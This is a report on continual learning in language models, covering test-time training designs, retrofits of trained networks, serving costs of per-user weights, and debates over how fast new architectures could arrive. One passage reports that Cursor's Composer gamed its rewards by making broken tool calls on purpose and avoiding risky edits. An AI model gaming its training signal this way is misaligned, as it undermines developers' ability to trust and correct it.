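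A retrofit could need little training and still perform worse than a network that had the new design from the start. In the fairest comparison, McLeish and colleagues trained two looped networks with the same layout on 120 billion tokens each. The network that began with layers from a trained Llama model did better on every test than the one that began with random weights. Extending the curves suggests that the randomly initialized network would need at least 950 billion tokens, and probably more, to match the other's prediction error. At this scale, the retrofit is clearly the better choice for a company that already owns a good model, though a network trained from scratch might eventually match or beat it.

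The same researchers compared their retrofitted TinyLlama with Huginn, a model built with a loop from the start and with more than four times as many weights. TinyLlama scored over 12 points higher on MMLU and about 10 points higher on GSM8K. But TinyLlama had been trained on nearly four times as much text, counting its original pretraining, so the result is weak evidence of which way of building a loop is better.

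Another comparison seems to favour native training, though the retrofitted models in it were weak at the task to begin with. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) tested how well models write instructions for outside software. The natively looped Ouro models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights, scored 79.3% and 86.4% after fine-tuning. Retrofitted versions of Llama and OLMo, with about a billion weights, scored 32.9% and 41.8%, compared with 21.4% and 39.1% without loops. Looping helped both most on tasks that needed several calls to the same function, where Llama rose from 14% to 31% and OLMo from 14.5% to 26.5%. OLMo lost about four points on the simplest tasks.

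Some differences appear to come from the training itself. Huginn can reuse one set of stored attention data across its loops to save memory, but when Iyengar and colleagues tried this on their retrofitted model, it became less accurate. In diffusion, the natively trained LLaDA had a perplexity of 4.1, much better than that of BYOD's low-compute conversions. And although developers can convert models to partly linear attention, the makers of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 pretrained their mixed designs from the start. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* lists such models with up to 2.8 trillion weights. A company that plans to train a new model anyway has less reason to retrofit an old one.

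### Where the evidence stops

Sparse attention is the only one of these changes with good public evidence from very large models. GLM-5, which uses it, was among the best downloadable models when it came out in February 2026, and Zhipu rated it comparable to Claude Opus 4.5. The looped retrofits and the Temporal Residual have been tested only on models with 4.2 billion weights or fewer. Leading American companies publish little about their architectures, so they may have tried such changes at a larger scale without saying so.

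The large conversions also had an easier goal than adding a missing ability, because their developers could use the old model's behaviour as a guide. The looped networks and the Temporal Residual improved reasoning in models that could already reason to some extent. Nobody has yet used a retrofit of this kind to give a large model an important ability it lacked entirely.

All of these retrofits also keep the usual training method, in which learning stops before the model is deployed. A network with a wholly different learning rule might be unable to use weights learned under the old rule, or might soon overwrite them. Modules that keep learning during use, such as those in Hope, test more directly whether existing weights remain usable after such a change.

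## Test-time training: models whose weights change in use

Test-time training updates some of a model's weights while someone is using it. The model reads a stretch of text, takes a small training step on it, and reads the next stretch with slightly different weights. Researchers call the weights that change "fast weights". Test-time training is the most direct attempt to supply continual learning, because the model stores what it learns in its weights rather than in written notes.

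Test-time training can be added to an existing model or built into a new one. Some researchers fine-tune an ordinary model on the problem it is given, some give a trained network new modules whose weights change in use, and others train a network from scratch to update its weights in use.

### One update, step by step

For each new stretch of input, the fast weights *W* change by the rule

*W* ← *W* − *η*∇ℓ(*W*).

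Here ℓ is the loss, a measure of how badly the network did on that input. The gradient ∇ℓ measures how much the loss changes when each weight increases slightly, and *η* is the step size. Ordinary training uses the same rule, but test-time training applies it after deployment. Nobody supplies right answers then, so the loss must come from the text itself. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) uses the next-token loss from pretraining. Many other designs turn each token into two lists of numbers, a key and a value, and train the fast weights to produce the value when given the key.

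Suppose the fast part of a network is a single weight of 0.5, which multiplies the key. The key is 2 and the value is 3. The network outputs 1, so the squared error is 4 and the gradient is 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8. With a step size of 0.05, the weight rises by 0.4 to 0.9. If the same key appears again, the network outputs 1.8 and the squared error falls to 1.44. Real systems do this for millions of weights at once. Most wait for several hundred tokens or more before each update, because updating after every token leaves the chips mostly idle.

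A normal pretrained model learns poorly this way, since pretraining chose its weights to work well as they are. An outer training stage therefore prepares the model for being updated. It works through each training text as if the model were already in use, making updates along the way, and then adjusts the starting weights *W*₀ to reduce

(1/*T*) Σ ℓₜ(*W*ₜ₋₁),

where *T* is the number of tokens and *W*ₜ₋₁ the weights the model has reached just before token *t*. Ordinary training would use *W*₀ throughout.

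Tandon and colleagues tested the difference on a toy transformer without attention, which could not remember anything before the current token. Updating its weights in use helped only slightly after ordinary training, but after the outer stage, the model predicted text almost as well as a transformer with full attention.

### Fine-tuning on the problem at hand

ARC puzzles show a few pairs of coloured grids and ask the solver to apply the same hidden rule to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembered answers are little help. Tandon and colleagues describe a successful experiment in which Akyürek and colleagues made altered copies of a puzzle's example pairs, fine-tuned a language model on them and then asked it for the answer. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, used a similar method. For each problem,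 a language model wrote easier versions, and AlphaProof practised on those with reinforcement learning.

Neither method needs a new architecture, but both restore the original weights after every problem, so the model can't carry what it learned into the next one. Keeping the changes can help much more when problems are related. In one robotics study, training on the robot's video feed helped far more when the researchers never reset the weights.

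A model can also train on a long document before answering questions about it. In *Self-Guided Test-Time Training for Long-Context LLMs* (2026), the model first picks out the relevant passages, then trains only on those. The paper cites a finding by Bansal and colleagues that, for long texts, this kind of training can be a better use of compute than writing out more reasoning.

The most ambitious recent version lets the model adjust its own weights. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) describes a November 2026 paper by Jiajun Fan and colleagues on a model with 27 billion weights. They gave the model a damaged version of itself to repair, and found that self-repair improved with model size. Downes thinks the paper could eventually be seen as a major turning point. Still, a damaged model has a working original to aim for, which a model learning a new job lacks.

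### Networks designed to learn in use

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, combine attention over recent text with a small memory network for older text. The memory's weights *M* change by

*S* ← *aS* − *θ*∇ℓ(*M*),  *M* ← (1 − *f*)*M* + *S*.

The gradient measures surprise, so familiar input barely changes the memory. *S* carries some of the surprise forward, which helps the memory keep what comes just after a surprising event. The number *f*, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old memory to erase. The model computes new values of *a*, *θ* and *f* for every token.

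The largest model in the *Titans* paper had 760 million weights and was trained on 30 billion tokens. Other researchers had trouble checking the results. *Titans Revisited* (2025), which rebuilt the design, notes that the original paper came without code and left several choices unspecified.

Most of the same team then designed Hope, which *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) presents as a step towards continual learning. In a transformer, attention adapts to every token but loses whatever leaves the context window. The feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, don't change after training. Hope fills the gap between the two with a chain of feed-forward blocks that update at different rates. The fast blocks adapt to new text but soon lose it, while the slow ones keep information longer. Hope also replaces attention with a version of Titans that can modify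 how it learns.

The largest Hope model trained from scratch had 1.3 billion weights and was trained on 100 billion tokens. It averaged 58.0% on eight tests of language and common sense, against 53.4% for a transformer and 56.8% for a Titans model of the same size. It could also do some tasks the transformer could not, such as telling whether a string of digits contains an odd or even number of ones. The transformer scored 46.4% on one set of strings and zero on another, while Hope got every string right.

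In another experiment, Hope was much worse than a transformer at finding exact details. The researchers trained the models on about 50 billion tokens and then hid several labelled items in a text of 16,000 tokens. The transformer found the requested item 61.4% of the time and Hope 14.8%. A version of Hope that kept normal attention scored 60.8%.

Tandon and colleagues found the same weakness in their design, end-to-end test-time training, a transformer whose attention reaches back only 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, the model updates the feed-forward blocks in the last quarter of its layers, so reading 128,000 tokens takes 128 updates. Each of those layers also has a second feed-forward block that stays frozen to protect what the model learned in pretraining.

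The researchers' largest model had 3 billion weights and trained on 164 billion tokens. It predicted text better than a transformer with full attention at every length up to 128,000 tokens, and processed a text of that length 2.7 times as fast. But when the researchers hid a number in such a text, the transformer found it 86% of the time and the new model 5%. When they hid a long random identifier, the scores were 64% and 3%. The weight updates compress the text, which discards details that seem unrelated to the rest. A model like this might learn the general habits of a workplace but still need a note to recall an account number.

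Training was also slow, because the outer stage has to calculate how every inner update depends on the starting weights. On texts of 8,000 tokens, it took 3.4 times as long as training the standard transformer. The researchers believe they could avoid most of the extra training time by starting from an ordinary pretrained model, but they left that for later work.

### Fitting learning parts to trained models

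In some experiments, Behrouz and colleagues started from pretrained Llama 3 models with about 3 and 8 billion weights. They kept the attention layers and used the trained feed-forward blocks as the starting point for Hope's fast and slow ones. As in other retrofits, the change can start small, since a step size near zero leaves the old blocks almost unchanged. The researchers then trained the models on 15 billion more tokens, about 0.1% of the number used to pretrain Llama 3.

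They tested whether the resulting models could learn two languages one after the other: Manchu, an endangered language of north-east China, and Kalamang, spoken by a small community in western New Guinea. The models were given material on each language in context and then translated phrases into English. For comparison, ordinary Llama models received the same 15 billion tokens of extra training, but with their feed-forward blocks frozen.

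When the models learned each language separately, the Hope versions did as well as the ordinary model or better. When they learned both in sequence, the ordinary model's scores fell sharply, almost to their level from pretraining alone. Hope did better with each added level of memory, and with three added levels it nearly matched the ordinary model's scores from learning each language separately.

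The modified Llama models also did best at learning new categories in sequence, such as 77 types of question from bank customers. They beat ordinary learning from the context window and two methods designed to prevent forgetting. These results are the most useful so far for the bolt-on claim because they show that weights trained in the usual way can still be useful after some of them start changing in use.

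These results don't show that the models could learn a job, since studying two languages in one session is very different from working somewhere for months. The researchers also left out Cartridges, a rival method that sometimes beats learning from the context window, because its computing requirements were too different for a simple comparison. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Hope's designers were "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". Ali Behrouz, the lead author, also doubted that the work was enough to solve continual learning.

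In *In-Place Test-Time Training*, Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026) change even less of the network. They use the last matrix in each chosen feed-forward block as the fast weights, so the existing layers stay in place. They also change what the updates store, so that a word is linked to the one that follows it. If a document says "the password is heron" and later repeats "the password is", the link from "is" to the next word makes "heron" more likely. Linking "is" only to itself would not help the model continue the sentence.

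The researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen3-4B with fast weights on about 35 billion more tokens, roughly 0.1% of its pretraining, and trained a control model the same way without fast weights. They did the same with two larger models. The table shows scores on RULER, the long-text tests that Zhipu used for its attention experiments.

| Model | Text length in tokens | Control | With fast weights |
|---|---|---|---|
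| Qwen3-4B | 4,000 | 96.6% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64,000 | 74.3% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 128,000 | 74.8% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 256,000 | 41.7% | 43.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64,000 | 81.6% | 83.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 64,000 | 67.9% | 70.6% |

The gains on long texts are consistent but small. For Qwen3-14B, the gain shrank from 2.7 to 1.2 points when both versions also used a standard technique for handling longer texts. The fast weights return to their original values at the start of each new document, so they help a model read a long document but don't let it remember that document when it starts another.

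Feng and colleagues also trained 4-billion-weight models from scratch, with and without fast weights, on 120 billion tokens each. On texts of 16,000 tokens, twice the length used in training, the standard model scored 6.6% and the one with fast weights scored 20.0%. That is a larger gain than in any of the retrofits, but the standard model was so weak at this length that the comparison is little help in judging whether retrofitting or training from scratch is better.

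Later work has adjusted the updates further. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) stores the model's own internal state for the next token instead of learning a separate target. *Select-TTT* (2026) builds on Feng and colleagues' method by making the updates selective.

### Why new learning overwrites old

The single-weight example also shows how forgetting happens. After the first update, the weight was 0.9 and the network output 1.8 for a key of 2, where the correct value is 3. Suppose the next update trains the network to output 0 for a key of 1. It currently outputs 0.9, so the gradient is 1.8 and the weight falls to 0.81. The output for the first key then drops to 1.62, further from 3. The update rule doesn't prevent this because the loss measures only the error on the newest input.

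Transformer reports some evidence that forgetting gets worse as language models grow, even though a larger network has more weights over which to spread what it learns. To reduce forgetting, developers can mix old training data with the new, which takes extra computing and requires them to keep the old data, or freeze most of the network, which limits how much it can learn. Resetting the fast weights protects the original model completely but also erases what the model has just learned.

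Hope's fast and slow blocks follow a theory of the brain in which the hippocampus stores new memories quickly, in groups of neurons that overlap relatively little, while the neocortex changes more gradually. People also seem to strengthen and reorganise memories later, during sleep. Behrouz and colleagues say this stage may matter even more than the one during or soon after learning, but Hope is modelled only on the earlier one.

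### Sutton and Javed's case for a different kind of learner

Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed, his former student and co-founder of the company Oak Lab, think the underlying problem is having a separate training phase at all. In an interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton objected even to the phrase "continual learning" because he considers all learning continual.

Their main argument is the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent can therefore only approximate the world roughly, and an approximation that suits one situation will be wrong in another, so the agent has to keep correcting it. For the same reason, they call synthetic (computer-generated) training data "a big mistake".

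Sutton also says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm from the same research group. Continual backprop trains a network as usual but regularly resets a few of its least useful units to random values, so the network keeps some fresh capacity. Its best-known results concern a related problem, in which networks trained for a long time gradually lose the ability to learn anything new. Nobody has shown that it can protect the knowledge in a leading language model. Oak Lab's goal is a mind with a trillion weights that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses.

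If Sutton and Javed are right that an agent should learn from its own experience rather than from human text, existing language models would be of little use as a starting point, and the missing capability would require training from scratch. The big world hypothesis alone doesn't imply that retraining is necessary, because it only gives a reason for weights to keep changing, and a retrofitted model's weights can do that too. The Llama experiments suggest that a pretrained network can tolerate some change of this kind, but nobody has published a test long enough to show whether it could keep learning for years.

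According to Transformer, Bing Liu thinks a system that learns as people do would have to gather its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was trying to solve, and add new knowledge without losing the old. These requirements would be hard to meet with either bolt-on modules or full retraining. Current methods, including Hope, still depend on people to prepare the data.

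### Products that already learn from their users

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (2026) says that no frontier model can learn from use by updating its weights. No leading company appears to have announced one that can since then.

The closest product on the market is Composer, the coding model in Cursor. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates all the model's weights and tests the result. The cycle takes about five hours. In a trial with Composer 1.5, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. For its smaller Tab model, Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step.

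This is a fast form of ordinary post-training, and everyone gets the same new version. Each update needs a very large batch of sessions because the rewards are so noisy, which means one user's correction has almost no effect. The company is looking at ways to adapt Composer to particular organisations.

Composer also learned bad habits from its rewards. At first, the training data left out any attempt in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so Composer began making broken calls on purpose when it was likely to fail, which spared it a bad reward. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose points for code it hadn't written. The company noticed both problems and changed the rewards. If a model learned separately from each user, many different versions of it could develop faults like these at once.

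### The cost of giving each user different weights

Giving each user their own weights would make a model less efficient to serve, because many users could no longer share one set. To generate a token, the chips have to read the model's weights from memory. A model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 140 gigabytes. If 100 people are using it at once, the chips can read those 140 gigabytes once and generate one token for each of them. If each person had a separate copy, the chips would have to read 14,000 gigabytes to generate the same 100 tokens.

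Learning also takes extra computing. By the European Commission's rule of thumb, a model that updated all its weights would need about three times as much computing to learn from text as to process it without learning. The designs differ in how much of the network they change. Titans updates only its memory network, while Hope can change almost all its weights in every session.

A cheaper way to personalise a model is an adapter, a small set of trained weights that works beside the frozen ones. The usual kind, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, calculates

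*y* = *Wx* + *B*(*Ax*),

where *W* is a frozen matrix and *A* and *B* are two much thinner ones. If *W* has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million weights. With a width of 16, *A* and *B* have about 262,000 between them, or 0.4% as many. The chips can calculate *Wx* for all the users together and add each person's small correction separately.

The table compares storage for a model the size of Llama 3 70B. The adapter covers two such matrices in each of 80 layers. The second row assumes the same share of fast weights as in Tandon and colleagues' 760-million-weight model, where 88 million weights changed in use.

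| Personal part | Size for one user | Size for a million users |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights | 140 gigabytes | 140 petabytes |
| Fast weights, 11.6% of the model | 16 gigabytes | 16 petabytes |
| Adapter | 84 megabytes | 84 terabytes |
| Note of 1,000 words | 6 kilobytes | 6 gigabytes |

A note takes up more memory once the model reads it. A thousand words make about 1,300 tokens, and at 320 kilobytes per token, Llama 3's temporary record of them takes up about 0.4 gigabytes. That is roughly five times the size of the adapter, and it grows with every page. Fast weights and adapters stay the same size however much the model learns, so they could become the more compact option for someone with years of history. But a small adapter has limited capacity. According to Transformer, adapters work for small updates but not for larger changes of skill.

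For these reasons, *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* predicts that learning in the weights will appear first where many people can share the updated model. A model provider could use it to keep a public model up to date with the news. A large company might pay for its own version that kept learning from its code, documents and internal messages. If 1,000 employees shared one 140-gigabyte copy, each would account for 0.14 gigabytes of storage, and the chips could again serve many people at once.

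Personal versions would also need a new approach to testing. Cursor can check Composer before each release because there is only one new version. A company with a million personal versions would have to test each one, and any of them could change again after the next conversation. Some users would try to teach their copies to behave badly.

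## Training a new architecture from scratch: how much delay it brings

If no retrofit can make a trained network keep learning for years, developers may have to start again from random weights. The case for expecting a slow transition then runs as follows:

1. A new architecture has little effect on the world until someone trains it at great scale.
2. Training it at that scale takes a long time.
3. Early versions will be weaker than the language models people already use.
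4. So people will see the change coming and have time to prepare.

This argument is narrower than AI researcher Paul Christiano's general case for gradual progress, because it depends on how companies train models. It may not hold if a new design needs little computing power, or if a company already owns all the chips it needs. A design that is weak at first might also go unnoticed instead of giving warning, since few people watch a research project that performs worse than a free chatbot.

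### What a developer would have to redo

A new architecture would disrupt some parts of development much more than others.

| Stage | New work | What carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Small trials | Comparing versions of the design and finding good training settings | Research staff, chips, standard tests |
| Chip software | Fast programs for the design's new calculations | Data centres, networks, general tools |
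| Pretraining | The whole run, from random weights | Text collections and the programs that clean them |
| Post-training | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Practice problems, automatic checkers, worked solutions from older models |
| Safety tests | Every test, and perhaps new ones for weights that change in use | Test questions, testing staff |

Pretraining is the largest single step, but it takes up a fairly small part of the development cycle. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson estimated that training a leading model took about three months, while companies released such models one to two years apart. Pretraining therefore took between an eighth and a quarter of the cycle. Companies already start from random weights whenever they build a new base model, so the restart itself would add no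 time if a company used the new architecture for a run it had already planned.

Most of the delay would come before the final training run. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, note that experiments make up most of the cost of developing a model. A new design needs its own training settings, and for the transformer these took years to find. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to increase a model's size much faster than its training data. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimate that by 2023 this correction would have reduced the compute needed for training by a factor of 3.7, if developers had followed each rule exactly. Retrofits can reduce the training that some trials need. *Priming* (2026) turns trained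 transformers into mixed designs with less than 0.5% of the original training tokens, so researchers can compare designs without pretraining each one.

Chip software is another likely source of delay, because a calculation runs quickly only after programmers have adapted it to the hardware. FlashAttention, a faster way of computing attention on the same chips, tripled the speed of some training setups. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) guesses that such work can make a hasty first version 20 times as efficient, and that a factor of 3 may still be left to gain many months later. Byrnes has never trained a language model and offers these as rough figures. If they are about right, a good design could look hopelessly slow in its first year because its software has not yet been optimized.

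### Davidson's model of repeated retraining

Davidson, who also led the 2023 survey of cheap improvements to AI models, asked whether retraining would hold back a software intelligence explosion. In that scenario, AI takes over AI research and finds better algorithms, which make the next AI a better researcher. Progress then keeps speeding up even if the number of chips stays fixed.

Davidson's theoretical estimate starts from *N*, the number of times software efficiency must double before progress becomes twice as fast. Software efficiency doubles when developers can train an equally capable model with half the compute. Davidson's best guess for *N* is 5, though it could be as low as 2 or higher than 10.

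Retraining adds a second step to each cycle of research. For the whole cycle to run twice as fast, both steps must take half as long. Five doublings achieve this for the research. To halve the training time as well, developers have to spend one more doubling on training an equally good model in half the time, when they could have trained a better model in the same time. Progress then needs *N* + 1 doublings to become twice as fast, so the acceleration takes

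(*N* + 1) / *N*

times as long. With *N* = 5 that is 6/5, or 20% longer. With *N* = 1 it would take twice as long, so retraining does most to slow the most extreme scenarios. The estimate assumes that research and training take turns, which overstates the delay, since researchers can keep working while a model trains. It also assumes that halving the compute always halves the training time, which may understate it.

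Davidson also built a spreadsheet that starts on the day a company finishes training an AGI with 10²⁹ operations over 100 days. In one version, all of that computing power then goes into research, and every improvement takes effect immediately. In the other, half goes into research and half into further training. As algorithms improve, each training operation achieves more, and after 60 days one is worth four of the original ones. Even then, the first 100 days of training still make up most of the total. Measured in the original operations, that total reaches 1.6 × 10²⁹ after 60 days, 2.5 × 10²⁹ after 100 and 1.3 × 10³⁰ after 200. The AI researchers' productivity rises in proportion to this total, so it grows slowly at first and then much faster.

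The table shows how many months pass before the spreadsheet's software efficiency becomes infinite. Real progress would reach some limit first, so the comparisons between columns matter more than the dates.

| Doublings needed for progress to become twice as fast | No retraining | First run of 100 days | First run of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
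| 2 | 3 months | 10 months | – |
| 1.5, with faster progress at the start | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

In the main case, 5 months become 16 if the first training run takes 100 days, and 10 if it takes 30. These delays are far longer than the theoretical estimate of 20% because of what Davidson assumes about the years before the spreadsheet begins. The theoretical estimate assumes that companies gradually shorten their training runs as software progress speeds up, so runs are already short and cause little delay by the time AI does all the research. In the spreadsheet, software is improving about ten times as fast as in 2025 at that point, but runs still last 100 days. The theoretical estimate therefore fits a gradual automation of research, while the spreadsheet fits a sudden one. Starting with 30-day runs brings the spreadsheet's result closer to the theoretical estimate, as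 this explanation would predict.

Davidson calls the work a rough research note. Both results describe a company that retrains repeatedly after AI has automated AI research, so neither estimates the delay from a single change of architecture. The spreadsheet also adds new training to the old total, so the company keeps the benefit of its first 100 days, which a company starting from random weights would lose. Ege Erdil, another AI researcher, made a version in which each model starts from scratch.

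How far a new model falls behind during training depends on when the company switches architecture. At the opening pace in Davidson's spreadsheet, software efficiency doubles about once a month, so a model that took 100 days to train would be more than three doublings, or about tenfold, behind when it was finished. Under the slower progress of 2025, it would have fallen much less far behind. A company that expected AI to take over its research soon would have good reason to change architecture before then, or to wait until it could train a new model in days.

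### How long the transformer took

The transformer is the obvious precedent for a slow transition. It dates from 2017, and ChatGPT, the first big commercial success built on it, came out in late 2022.

At first the design brought a useful but moderate gain. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimate that a transformer needed about a seventh as much compute as earlier designs to perform equally well. Over nine years, better algorithms of all kinds had cut the compute needed by a factor of about 20,000. The transformer's share was

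log 7 / log 20,000 ≈ 20%,

or nearly two years of ordinary algorithmic progress. They add that this may understate its importance, since the transformer may also have made it easier to put larger amounts of compute to good use.

Scott Alexander responds to the precedent in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), arguing that companies spent most of those five years scaling up and that "we've already scaled up". He argues that a leading company that believed in a new design could give it an enormous amount of compute at once. The growth in compute supports this. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year, or more than a thousandfold over five years. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A company with 100,000 chips like those in the earlier cost example could match that in less than five days. Even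 if poor chip software made the new design run 20 times slower, training would take about three months.

But developers did more than scale up models between 2017 and 2022. Alexander's own list of landmarks includes training on human ratings, which turned models that continued text into chatbots that answered questions. Developers also had to learn how to balance model size against data. They could reuse much of that knowledge for a new design that trained on text. A design that learned mainly from its own experience, as Rich Sutton wants, would need new methods, and nobody knows how long those would take to find.

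Alexander also tries to estimate when the next such design will arrive, using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that things tend to last about as long again as they have lasted already. If a period has gone on for *s* years, the chance that it lasts at least *t* more is

*s* / (*s* + *t*).

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the formula gives a 50% chance of a comparable advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, it gives a 50% chance within 16 years and a 25% chance within about five. These estimates are weak because each rests on a single past interval. Alexander thinks the real wait will be shorter, since the number of AI researchers has grown quickly and AI can now help with the research.

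Alexander expects that leading companies will not risk money on a replacement while language models keep improving with scale. If progress stalled, they would spend a few confused months trying existing proposals, and then scaling would resume from where it had stopped. Alexander thinks the delay would be short because somebody would already have invented the replacement and tested it at small scale. A short delay therefore depends on how well small tests can identify a good design.

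### Designs whose advantage grows with scale

Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, older networks that read text one token at a time and keep a running summary. They trained networks with 1.6 million to 29 million weights. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly poor level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating the trend, the researchers estimated a gap of about 77 times at 2017 levels of compute and 352 times at 2023 levels.

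So the transformer's compute-equivalent gain was not a fixed number. If two designs both improve steadily with compute *C* but at different rates, the gain of one over the other follows

*f*(*C*) = *k* · *C*^*γ*,

where *k* and *γ* are constants. Suppose *γ* is 0.2, so that every thousandfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 4. A new design that needed twice as much compute as a transformer in a trial of 10²⁰ operations would then need only half as much in a run of 10²³. Anyone who saw only the trial would probably have abandoned it.

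Gundlach and colleagues raise this possibility but give no historical example of it. The transformer was well ahead even in their smallest experiments. Their large figures are also extrapolated from very small networks and depend on exactly how quickly LSTMs improve with scale, which few people have studied.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) similarly concludes, from a review of published work and some small tests, that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to show their value. Josephson puts the transformer's gain at 10 to 50 times at large scale, while three improvements that work at any size gave a combined gain of only 3.5 times on a model with 165 million weights. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, seemed to have little point when researchers tested it on small models in 2019, but it became important once models had grown.

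If the best designs outperform others only at large scale, finding one takes longer, and few organisations can do it. But because more compute is now available, a design with this kind of advantage over the transformer would be much easier to notice than it would have been in 2017, and its first large version could be further ahead. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* asks what would happen if nobody had discovered the transformer until 2026. Even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by so much at today's scale that researchers could hardly miss it.

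A small test can also make a design look better than it is. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022) found that an architecture that does well with one amount of compute may do badly with another, and suggested that this risk may be why most of the largest models of the time used plain designs. The Chinese company MiniMax had this problem when it combined full attention with a kind that needs less compute. According to MiniMax's *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, the mixture looked as good as full attention in small trials and on the standard tests, but at larger scale it was clearly worse at reasoning that combines several facts. LMSYS (2025), a group that builds software for running language models, explains why such faults are expensive to rule out. Researchers can design a cheap test for a known weakness, but a good result may not hold at the next size up, and no set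 of tests covers everything.

MiniMax went back to full attention for its M2 model. On one long-text task, replacing some of the full attention with attention to nearby words had cut the score from 90 to 72. VentureBeat reported that by May 2026 the company was preparing an M3 model with a new form of sparse attention. The mistake affected one generation of models, so the delay was real but only a matter of months. The change also involved only attention, and a design with an unfamiliar way of learning could have more hidden faults.

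Lourie and colleagues think small tests have misled researchers largely because of bad tuning. Small models are very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Among randomly chosen settings, 7.9% came close to the best result for a model with 4 million weights, compared with 28.1% for one with 134 million. When the team tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could see no reliable relation between size and performance, but with 256 they could accurately predict the results of larger models. The smallest models each took less than an hour on one chip, so the whole search was practical.

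The team then used the method to test whether a transformer should rescale its numbers before or after each layer's calculation. The field took years to settle on rescaling first. Small experiments gave the same answer and showed the advantage growing with model size. This is encouraging, but the researchers already knew the right answer, and their largest model had only 268 million weights. They also warn that small errors build up when people use such results to predict the exact performance of much larger models.

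In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) found that researchers could have developed half of 36 pretraining innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with no more compute than GPT-2 took to train in 2019, or with only eight Nvidia H100 chips. This is another reason to think that good ideas can come from small experiments. The finding is compatible with Gundlach and colleagues' results because Barnett counts innovations, while they measure how large the gains were. Many modest improvements came from small experiments, but two changes whose gains grow with scale, the transformer and a better balance of model size and data, account for 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale.

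Davidson objected to Josephson's conclusion, arguing that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few organisations can afford the largest runs. Josephson answered that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of top chips, enough to reveal many effects of scale. If both are right, the delay would be short for the few companies that can run such experiments often, and much longer for everyone else.

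### Byrnes's case for a sudden change

The slow-transition argument assumes that the replacement will need about as much compute as a language model. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects it to need very little. Byrnes believes that language models will never become superintelligent, however much companies extend them, and that superintelligence will come from a design that learns the way the human brain does.

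Byrnes's main evidence is the brain. The cortex, its outer layer, is a fairly uniform structure that learns almost everything after birth. The instructions for building it fit in a small genome, and people with the same basic brain invented farming, science and rockets. Byrnes infers from this that a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" exists and that nobody has found it yet.

Byrnes guesses that an AI built on the new architecture could run at human level and speed on about one gaming graphics chip, and that training it from random weights would take less than a thousandth of the compute used for language models in 2022. In practice, researchers would probably use ten or so H100 chips and finish in a couple of weeks. Running at half their top speed, ten H100s would perform about 6 × 10²¹ operations in that time. The example model's 10²⁶ operations are more than 16,000 times as many.

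On these assumptions, the argument for a slow transition almost entirely fails. Training takes weeks, and tens of thousands of groups can afford it. Byrnes expects only 0 to 30 person-years of research between the first results that look relevant to AGI and the arrival of superintelligence, by which Byrnes means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. The scenario *AI 2027* allows millions of person-years for the same gap. Byrnes expects the gap to last between zero and two years, and at the low end, one training run could pass both points in the same week.

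Byrnes expects the interval to be so short because he thinks nearly all the difficulty comes before it. Language models gain their abilities by imitating human writing, which makes them useful early but, in Byrnes's view, limits how far they can go beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work out an understanding of the world for itself. Until then, language models would outperform it at everything, and few people would use it or pay attention to it. Once it reached human level, the same process could take it further with little extra work. Byrnes compares this to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which started from random play and surpassed the best human players by continuing to practise.

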